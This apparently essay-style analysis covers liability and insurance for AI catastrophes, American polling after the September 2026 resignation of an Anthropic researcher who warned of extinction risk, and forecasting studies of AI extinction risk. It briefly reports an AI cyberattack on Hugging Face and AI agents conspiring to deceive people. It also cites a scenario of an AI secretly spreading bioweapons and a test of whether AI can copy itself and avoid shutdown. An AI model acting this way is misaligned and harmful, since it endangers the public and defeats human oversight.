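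Viscusi and Zeckhauser expect officials to know less than the industry, so they suggest asking other companies to bid. Each bidder would name a price for taking on 5% of the damage above the operator's resources, and the charge for all of that damage would be twenty times the lowest bid. In the example, 5% is $49 billion, and a fair bid would be $49 million. But a bidder that could not pay $49 billion would have the same reason as the operator to downplay the risk, and its bid would be too low. Strict financial requirements, however, can shut out small companies that are efficient and careful.

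### Applying this to AI

The leading AI developers are worth far more than $10 billion, but the same mechanism applies if their systems could cause trillions of dollars in damage. And much of their value consists of expected profits, which a disaster could wipe out before any victim was paid.

The two-tier system would work only for harm that leaves courts and a government standing. Even then, someone has to set the tax. Gabriel Weil has proposed another way to reach the uninsurable part, which is to add punitive damages when a smaller accident of the same kind occurs. Suppose that each year an AI company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion accident and a 0.005% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $50 million a year, but the company's expected liability for it is only $500,000. A court could make up the difference by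 adding $4.95 billion to the damages for the smaller accident:

0.01 × $4.95 billion = $49.5 million a year

The company could afford this total of about $6 billion. If the smaller accident had a probability of only 0.1%, the court would have to add $49.5 billion, which the company could not pay. If no smaller accident happened, the court would have no case in which to add damages. Weil therefore accepts that liability can deter large accidents only when they are associated with smaller, likelier ones.

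The same precautions must also work against both accidents. Otherwise, a developer might stop its systems from making small, embarrassing mistakes without making a catastrophe less likely. It would then escape the damages and remove the warnings that people could have learned from. Weil therefore wants the extra damages to depend on how far the precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger one. To judge this, courts would need technical evidence that may not exist yet.

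A near miss may also leave no one with grounds to sue. In 1991, seawater from a leaking pipe flooded an emergency generator at Fukushima Daiichi. The leak showed that the plant's generators were vulnerable to flooding, a weakness that mattered when the tsunami struck twenty years later, but no resident had suffered harm to sue over.

Insurers could act without waiting for an accident. They can charge careless companies more, inspect them, refuse to cover the worst and pay for safety research. But insurance also weakens a company's reason to be careful, because someone else will pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect, and that it is most promising for catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, does not expect insurance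 to reduce the risk of such catastrophes without a law. He suggests requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. A developer could not insure only with its own subsidiary, since the money at risk would still be the developer's own.

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed accident scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate their probability and cost. The idea comes from American terrorism insurance, where the government in one exercise asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The method would help with dangers that nobody has imagined or costed. But TEPCO had a scenario, a wave height and a probability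 and still put off acting, which suggests that the method may not be enough.

Insurers mostly tried to limit their exposure to AI in 2025 and 2026. In late 2025, several large American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, made exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. A few specialists instead began selling policies against errors by chatbots and AI agents. These errors cause frequent, modest losses, which insurers can learn to price.

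Legislators have done more to establish who can sue than to ensure that companies could pay. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. A separate European directive treats software as a product and makes its producer liable for injuries caused by defects, without requiring proof of negligence. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 to apply product liability to AI systems. Such rules make it easier for an injured person to win, but they add little deterrence once the damage exceeds everything the company owns. State laws that require developers to report incidents or undergo audits could help indirectly by giving insurers some of the evidence they need to price coverage.

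## The September 2026 warnings about AI: how the public responded

Jacob Coxon announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He was 27 and had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes his accusation that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and can improve itself. He called their safety work inadequate rather than fake. He said that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

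The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for getting a superintelligence to pursue those goals. According to Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called the estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight. CBS, the Guardian and Axios also covered the story, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Hopkins's newsletter article *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026) reports that Coxon's post had 104 million views.

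On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. President Trump replied on 14 September that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that Trump thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In another post, quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026), he mocked the fear that robots would be "marching into our Cities".

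### Polls before and after the warnings

Pollsters had been asking Americans about AI and human extinction since 2023. YouGov ran two polls that April, soon after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and WIOD's *Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth* (2023) reports another from August. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* covers a survey from late 2024, and SmarterArticles covers one that YouGov conducted for Yahoo News in October 2025. The magazine The Argument polled voters three months before the warnings and reported the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Soon after the warnings, the London firm Public First ran a poll for Politico, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes,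 and Quinnipiac University Poll ran another, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Date | Poll and sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov, 1,000 citizens | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| August 2023 | YouGov, reported by WIOD, registered voters | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
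| November–December 2024 | MarketingProfs, 1,110 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo News and YouGov, reported by SmarterArticles, 1,770 adults | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument, 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First, reported by The Express Tribune, 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
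| 30 September 2026 (published) | Quinnipiac University Poll, adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The results range from 27% to 78%, and much of the variation probably comes from the wording. It is easier to agree that AI "could someday" be a threat than that extinction is likely. The fall from 53% to 27% between October 2025 and June 2026 is also hard to attribute to a change of opinion, since the two polls used different questions and The Argument surveyed only registered voters.

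Polls that repeat a question are a better guide to changes in opinion. According to YouGov, the share of people concerned that AI will end the human race fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024, then rose during 2025. The rise was uneven. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while concern among conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

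In April 2023, YouGov checked whether its question about AI was frightening people. Its first poll, of 20,810 adults, had asked beforehand whether AI would overtake human intelligence and had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". In the second poll, YouGov dropped the question about intelligence, moved the one about risks to later and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. Ten per cent chose that answer, but 46% were again concerned.

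The second poll also asked about eight other ways the human race might end. Two-thirds of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons and two-thirds about world war, followed by a pandemic (53%), climate change (52%), AI (46%), an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%). Since a quarter of the public said they were concerned about aliens ending humanity, people clearly don't have to be very worried to answer "somewhat concerned".

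### Concern and priority

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a person acts or votes on, which can differ greatly from how worried the person says they are. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Some 25% of voters thought extinction was likely and did not put AI in their top two.

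By subtraction, about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5% (4 in 73) of all other voters. Believing that AI would probably end humanity therefore made little difference to the priority people gave it, and most of those who ranked it highly must have had other reasons. The figures are rounded, so the true difference could be somewhat larger.

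Voters still ranked AI below everyday concerns after the September warnings. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), published by Gallup on 29 October, listed the economy, health care and the Iran war as voters' top priorities. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported another survey in which the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI.

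Many people support action despite the low ranking. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults that AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, conducted on 24–28 September. In that survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the Politico poll, 48% thought AI was already good enough and wanted a pause, while 31% wanted development to continue.

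"Don't care", the phrase in The Argument's headline, is too strong for these results. A question that allows only two answers cannot separate people who rank AI third from people who never think about it, and in 2026 AI was competing with a war and the cost of living. Voters may also see little point in choosing a candidate because of AI if they see no difference between the parties on it. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

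People fear AI and use it anyway, but that is not strong evidence of indifference either. SmarterArticles points out that 85% of chatbot users in the October 2025 survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. One person who stops using a chatbot loses that benefit and barely reduces the danger. Herders on a common pasture face the same problem, and it would arise even among people who judged the risk perfectly.

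### Remembered incidents and films

If the public responded as it did because people remember no AI catastrophe, they should underestimate the danger until one happens and take it more seriously afterwards. The first half of this prediction fits the polls poorly, since people can evidently think an event likely without remembering an example. No AI system had caused a catastrophe by September 2026, yet 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% had called this outcome likely almost a year earlier.

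Several incidents in 2026 might have served as examples. In July, OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Amodei cited it as a reason to slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. The Associated Press described a series of hacks that showed AI agents could conspire to deceive people.

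The available polls show no clear jump in concern after these events. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Some opinions of AI were already getting worse before the attack on Hugging Face. According to an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026. The availability account also does not easily explain the contrast between liberals and conservatives, since both could hear about the same incidents. Political loyalties seem to explain it better, although the two groups may also follow different news.

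The attack may have been too distant from most people's lives. Joe Wiggins, who writes about the psychology of investing, argues in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* (2026) that attitudes could change radically after an event that people felt directly, such as a long power cut. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court decision that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI a priority for voters.

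One result in The Argument's poll supports this view. In most industries, voters opposed a ban on automation, but they did not oppose one in software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries most exposed to AI. People may take a harm more seriously once they can see it happening, even to someone else.

Films could give people false memories of catastrophes they have never experienced. Wiggins suggests that the most upsetting image many people have of AI comes from *Terminator 2*. Ball, a science writer, argues that the AI industry has profited from a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. But films alone do not seem to be enough to create concern, since alien invasions and asteroids, which also feature in films, came last and third from last in YouGov's 2023 poll. The public appears to distinguish dangers it finds plausible from those that are only easy to picture.

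A familiar film can also make a warning easier to dismiss. Trump's marching robots come from films, but the scenarios that worry researchers often don't start with robot armies. In one such scenario, quoted in Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), an AI secretly infects most of humanity with biological weapons. Someone who pictures the film version and finds it silly may reject the warning without considering what the researchers fear.

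The 2023 poll does show that naming a cause makes a danger feel worse. 43% of Americans were concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. This is inconsistent, because nuclear weapons are only one way the human race could end. People made the same error with flight insurance against terrorism. Polls that name AI probably exaggerate how much people worry about it when they aren't being polled.

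### Does 1% or 10% matter?

People who disregard probability would have reacted in much the same way if Hubinger had given a probability of 1%. The polls in the table cannot show whether the public disregarded probability, because the pollsters asked people for their own opinions and did not tell different groups different probabilities.

The usual question of how "concerned" people are about extinction makes the problem worse. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* observed that "concerned" could mean either how worried people are after allowing for how unlikely extinction is, or how bad they think it would be if it happened. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny and the outcome terrible could honestly answer "very concerned" or "not at all concerned".

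People seem to separate concern from likelihood to some extent. In the 2023 poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end the human race, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI, the figures were 44% and 46%. The gap for an act of God is not necessarily an error, because some religious people may expect such an ending and welcome it.

In the Politico poll, 17% of respondents said AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it "moderate". Probably fewer than a sixth of Americans live as if they were almost certain of this. In 2023, 18% of respondents told YouGov that the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, from any cause. Some of these answers may express general gloom or dislike of AI more than an estimate of probability.

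Even a public that went strictly by expected loss might rank AI about equally highly whether the chance of extinction was 1% or 10%. With some 340 million people in the United States, a 10% chance is an expected loss of 34 million American lives. A 1% chance is still 3.4 million, nearly three times the country's deaths from Covid-19. Either number would put AI near the top of most lists. But people should be willing to give up more for safety if the chance is 10%. A measure that halves the danger would then remove five percentage points of risk, compared with half a point at 1%, so it should be worth ten times as much.

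An experiment could use this difference by telling randomly chosen groups that experts put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Researchers would then ask how long a delay in new medicines or how large a tax people would accept to halve that chance. If the answers barely varied between groups, as in Sunstein's experiment on cancer risks, people would be neglecting probability.

Wiggins offers another comparison that someone could test in an experiment. Imagine a new kind of nuclear power that is cheap and abundant but has a 10% chance of killing everyone over the next fifty years. He thinks most people would hold off building it, although they tolerate AI development when a researcher gives similar odds over a much shorter period. In his view, the word "nuclear" brings bombs and meltdowns to mind, while AI feels like a helpful tool. He may be right, but AI differs in other ways. People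 already use it and can see its benefits, and many doubt the estimate of its danger, whereas in the thought experiment the 10% is a given.

YouGov ran a small experiment on wording in April 2023, randomly giving people one of three questions about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57% with a plain question, 61% with one that mentioned the technology leaders and their fears, and 60% with one that added the critics' reply. With about 330 people in each group, differences of this size could easily be chance. The wording with the leaders' fears had drawn 69% support in the larger poll earlier that month, which suggests that the timing, the earlier questions or the sample mattered more than the arguments.

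Frequent use of AI does not seem to have reassured people, although familiarity might be expected to make it feel harmless. In the same poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so frequent users were not just more anxious about everything. However, they may have been younger, which could explain some of the gap, since 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI, twice the share among those aged 65 and over.

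### Extinction and lost jobs

Besides extinction, the most obvious worry about AI is job loss. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten Americans consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same of protecting workers. Losing control of AI could kill everyone, so the similarity of these ratings looks like a clear case of scope insensitivity.

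This evidence is weaker than it looks. A person who rates protecting workers as extremely important cannot rate preventing extinction any higher. Keeping AI under human control is also a vague aim, which many people may associate with faulty cars or chatbots. Job losses are also much more likely than extinction. According to TechSpot's *52% of Americans now more concerned than excited about AI*, 71% of Americans told Pew Research Center in June 2026 that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% two years earlier.

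Lost jobs are easy to picture. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own. He could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. McClain and Park (2026) find in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that young adults' concern about AI has kept rising, and they link it to fears about work.

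Yet people do not always worry more about jobs than about extinction. In the late 2024 survey, 36% were concerned about AI ending the human race, while 72% were not concerned about losing their own job or having their hours cut. YouGov found that concern about extinction rose during 2025, while fewer people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. The results depend largely on whether pollsters ask about jobs in general or the respondent's own.

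To test scope insensitivity properly, a survey would have to make people choose. It could ask them to divide a fixed budget between retraining workers and preventing an AI catastrophe, and vary the number of jobs and lives at stake. Americans ranked extinction low in research by Coleman and colleagues, so many would probably favour the workers, but that research was about extinction from all causes.

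Nearby harms can also provoke stronger opposition than global ones. EconoTimes cites a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. This does not show that they fear extinction, because people can oppose a data centre over their electricity bills without having an opinion on superintelligence. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that opposition to data centres and fear of AI are separate.

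### Experts compared with the public

AI should be a good test of Wiener's prediction that experts worry more than the public about uncommons risks, because AI developers have access to evidence that most people never see.

Surveys that asked both groups the same questions give little support to this prediction. In 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts and found that 56% of the experts, but only 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. The public was also more pessimistic about jobs. However, these questions were about AI's general effects, and an expert can expect great benefits and still fear a small chance of catastrophe.

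YouGov came closer to the right question when it asked about the possibility that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. Nearly the same share of people were concerned among all Americans (41%) as among those who had ever worked in the technology industry (43%). But the industry employs salespeople and accountants as well as AI researchers, so we can't infer much about experts from this result.

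Members of the public who know more about AI seem to worry more about it. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending humanity, compared with 36% overall. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tested people's knowledge instead of asking them to rate it. High scorers were more likely to consider the risks a good reason not to develop the technology. This fits Wiener's reasoning, but it is uncertain whether knowledge causes the worry, because people who are already worried may read more about AI.

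Neither group of professionals is a neutral sample, because people who expect AI to do great harm are less likely to choose a career building it, and people who aren't worried are less likely to become safety researchers. Experts also disagree in public. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the risks overblown in the same month that Hinton endorsed Hubinger's estimate.

Compared with the experts, the public looks complacent in its priorities but not in its opinions. Hubinger works on AI risk for a living, while most voters who think AI will probably end humanity base their votes on other issues. Wiener's prediction may therefore hold for how people act on the risk, even if it fails for what they say about it.

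### An availability cascade?

Several critics, by contrast, think that human extinction from AI receives too much attention. The economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described how this could happen in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). In an availability cascade, someone expresses alarm and others repeat it, which makes the danger seem more plausible and leads still more people to repeat it. The cascade continues because people with little information of their own treat other people's alarm as evidence, and people with doubts keep quiet to avoid appearing callous or foolish. Campaigners whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs may set off a cascade deliberately.

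One of their examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste. They argued that alarm spread in the late 1970s and led to costly policies, although the evidence of harm to residents' health was weak.

The events of September 2026 resemble this pattern. Ball thinks it odd that a junior researcher's resignation caused such a debate when Coxon's and Hubinger's claims were not new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned of the danger in a 2014 book, and Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Someone who read Hubinger's estimate in ten news stories may have felt that the evidence was growing, even though all ten stories repeated the same person's opinion.

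However, the polls do not show that a cascade created the concern. Eleven months before Coxon resigned, more than half the public already thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. The open letter of March 2023 might have started an earlier cascade, since concern was higher that April than in late 2024, but checking this would require polls from before the letter. A nationwide cascade should also have raised concern among conservatives as well as liberals, but YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The president may have started a smaller cascade in the opposite direction among Republicans.

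September also brought some new information. The risk was an old subject, but the public had seldom heard the head of alignment research at a leading company say that it had no plan. The July cyberattack was new too. People who became more worried after learning these things were not necessarily following the crowd.

A cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one, and Kuran and Sunstein accepted that cascades sometimes draw attention to neglected problems. Caviola and colleagues found that pressure to conform can also suppress warnings.

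### The charge of hype

Ball's main complaint is that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. He argues that journalists and politicians lack the means to criticise technologists' claims, and that companies have exploited this by promoting a myth of geniuses whose inventions are too powerful for others to understand. The linguist Emily Bender has made a related objection to how news outlets decide who counts as an expert on AI.

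Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks the warnings work as advertising. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he argues that companies seeking enormous sums from investors need to seem to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that a product said to be capable of ending civilisation will seem capable of routine work such as office emails. He also notes that the 2023 letter warned of an out-of-control race and that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment followed it.

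Coxon had anticipated the charge and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He was leaving the industry, so he had less to gain from promoting it than an executive would. Serazio answers that a sincere warning can still help sell the product, whether or not anyone intends it to. This is plausible, but it is a claim about the effects of warnings and gives no reason to think they are false. Serazio also allows that the risks may be real.

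The effect on sales is uncertain too. Stocks slipped on 14 September, after Amodei and Altman called for slower development, because a slower build-out would reduce demand for chips and construction materials. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He was criticizing their business sense, but his question also counts against the idea that the warnings were advertising. A cynic could reply that established companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

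About half the people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the leaders were marketing their products. Wennerberg, a blogger who accepts that the researchers are sincere, blames their tone for the remaining doubt. Most people who expected the world to end would be frantic, he writes, but Hubinger announced it as if it were a curious fact. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so deference to the industry does not explain the public's concern very well.

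Critics also fear that talk of extinction distracts people from existing harms. Wennerberg reports that the technology critic Paris Marx calls the apocalyptic scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that plays down more ordinary problems. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants news headlines about AI catastrophes, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

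The public's answers in September 2026 were similar. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans feared AI would act on its own to harm people but wanted development slowed, not stopped. Worrying about one danger does not seem to have kept people from worrying about others, at least in their answers to pollsters. Newspaper front pages and legislative calendars have less room for several dangers at once, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not cover them.

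Judging whether the danger gets too much attention requires some idea of its probability, though Ball says the real dispute is over how the industry frames it. If AI had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone within a decade, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives, and a month of headlines would look like an overreaction. At Hubinger's 10%, the expected loss is 800 million lives, and the issue gets far too little attention when only 6% of voters put it in their top two.

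## Forecasters on AI extinction: disagreement or neglect

Whether AI gets too little attention depends on how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and people who have studied the question give very different estimates. Someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely may have ignored the warnings, or may have weighed them and disagreed. To tell which, researchers have to find out how the person reached that opinion. Two projects did this by having experts and skilled forecasters argue about AI for weeks or months.

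### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate, biological threats or existential risk in general.

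According to the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, participants would work at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and earn between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on their engagement and accuracy. The organisers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so they rewarded things they could check. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes prizes for accuracy on questions with answers due in 2024 and 2030, and for predicting other participants' answers. Participants could also earn money by persuading others.

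Participants first made forecasts alone. Then superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. The organisers then merged the groups so the two sides could debate, and finally showed each merged group what the others had written. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. The AI rows give the forecasts of AI experts, and the other rows give those of experts in all fields.

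| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Any cause reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 1% | 6% |

The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that the two groups gave similar answers wherever there was clear past data, such as how often the World Health Organization declares emergencies, but disagreed about things that had never happened.

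The debate hardly changed anyone's mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this hard to explain if the participants were weighing the evidence carefully. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions about the distant future, where they would not soon be proved wrong.

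The forecasters considered the question over four months, but they may have given AI less thought than that suggests. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whom Alexander quotes, complained that the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions and that he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He wrote that many other superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before.

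### Eight weeks on AI alone

The institute's next study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, addressed this complaint. In it, 22 people spent April and May 2023 on AI alone. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

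The sceptics read arguments for taking the risk seriously and questioned specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's view before discussing it. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics (2%) was still below the lowest in the concerned group (2.4%). Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, not because of anything the sceptics said.

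Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap well. Both also expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

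The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and expected humans to do badly once something more intelligent existed. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were similar. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI, such as the loss of half the population, and the concerned group gave 40%.

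Participants also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. An illustration by Rosenberg and colleagues helps to explain why even a good question moves people so little. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks a warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. If it appears, the estimate rises to 3.37%, and if not, it falls to 0.41%. The average has to equal the starting figure:

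0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

So a sceptic could take full account of a serious warning sign and remain far below 20%. But the sceptics named evidence that would change their minds, mainly real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. People who were ignoring the subject would have had no reason to name any.

The sceptics also did not think a low probability justified doing nothing. One said that "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought policy should be the same whether AI had a 1% or a 25% chance of killing 60% of humanity, since both were "too damn high". The sceptics' median probability for an event of that size was 1%. With 8 billion people alive, that implies an expected loss of at least 48 million lives before 2100, or about 620,000 a year, roughly as many as HIV kills. A government that cited the sceptics to justify ignoring AI would therefore be neglecting the risk even by their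 estimates.

### What the two sides disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses a very different method and also suggests that the dispute is about how the world works. The study used language models to break down interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast into the premises behind each guest's conclusions. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and seldom about present facts. Values mattered more in a separate debate about AI companions.

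The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely. LeCun argued that every technological breakthrough has prompted countermeasures, so people can make AI safe step by step. Yampolskiy, who was not debating LeCun directly, argued that an existential risk offers no second chance. LeCun's argument relies on learning from experience, which Wiener thinks societies cannot do with an uncommons risk. LeCun's optimism is reasonable if early AI failures are small and instructive, but past countermeasures are poor evidence if the first serious failure could cause extinction.

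These podcast guests chose to talk about AI in public, so they are not typical of people who doubt the warnings, and neither are the forecasters. Someone who has never thought about the subject may also put the risk at 0.1%, but neither study covers such people.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

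| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

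Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more than experts, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers. Experts tended to expect faster technological change than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50.

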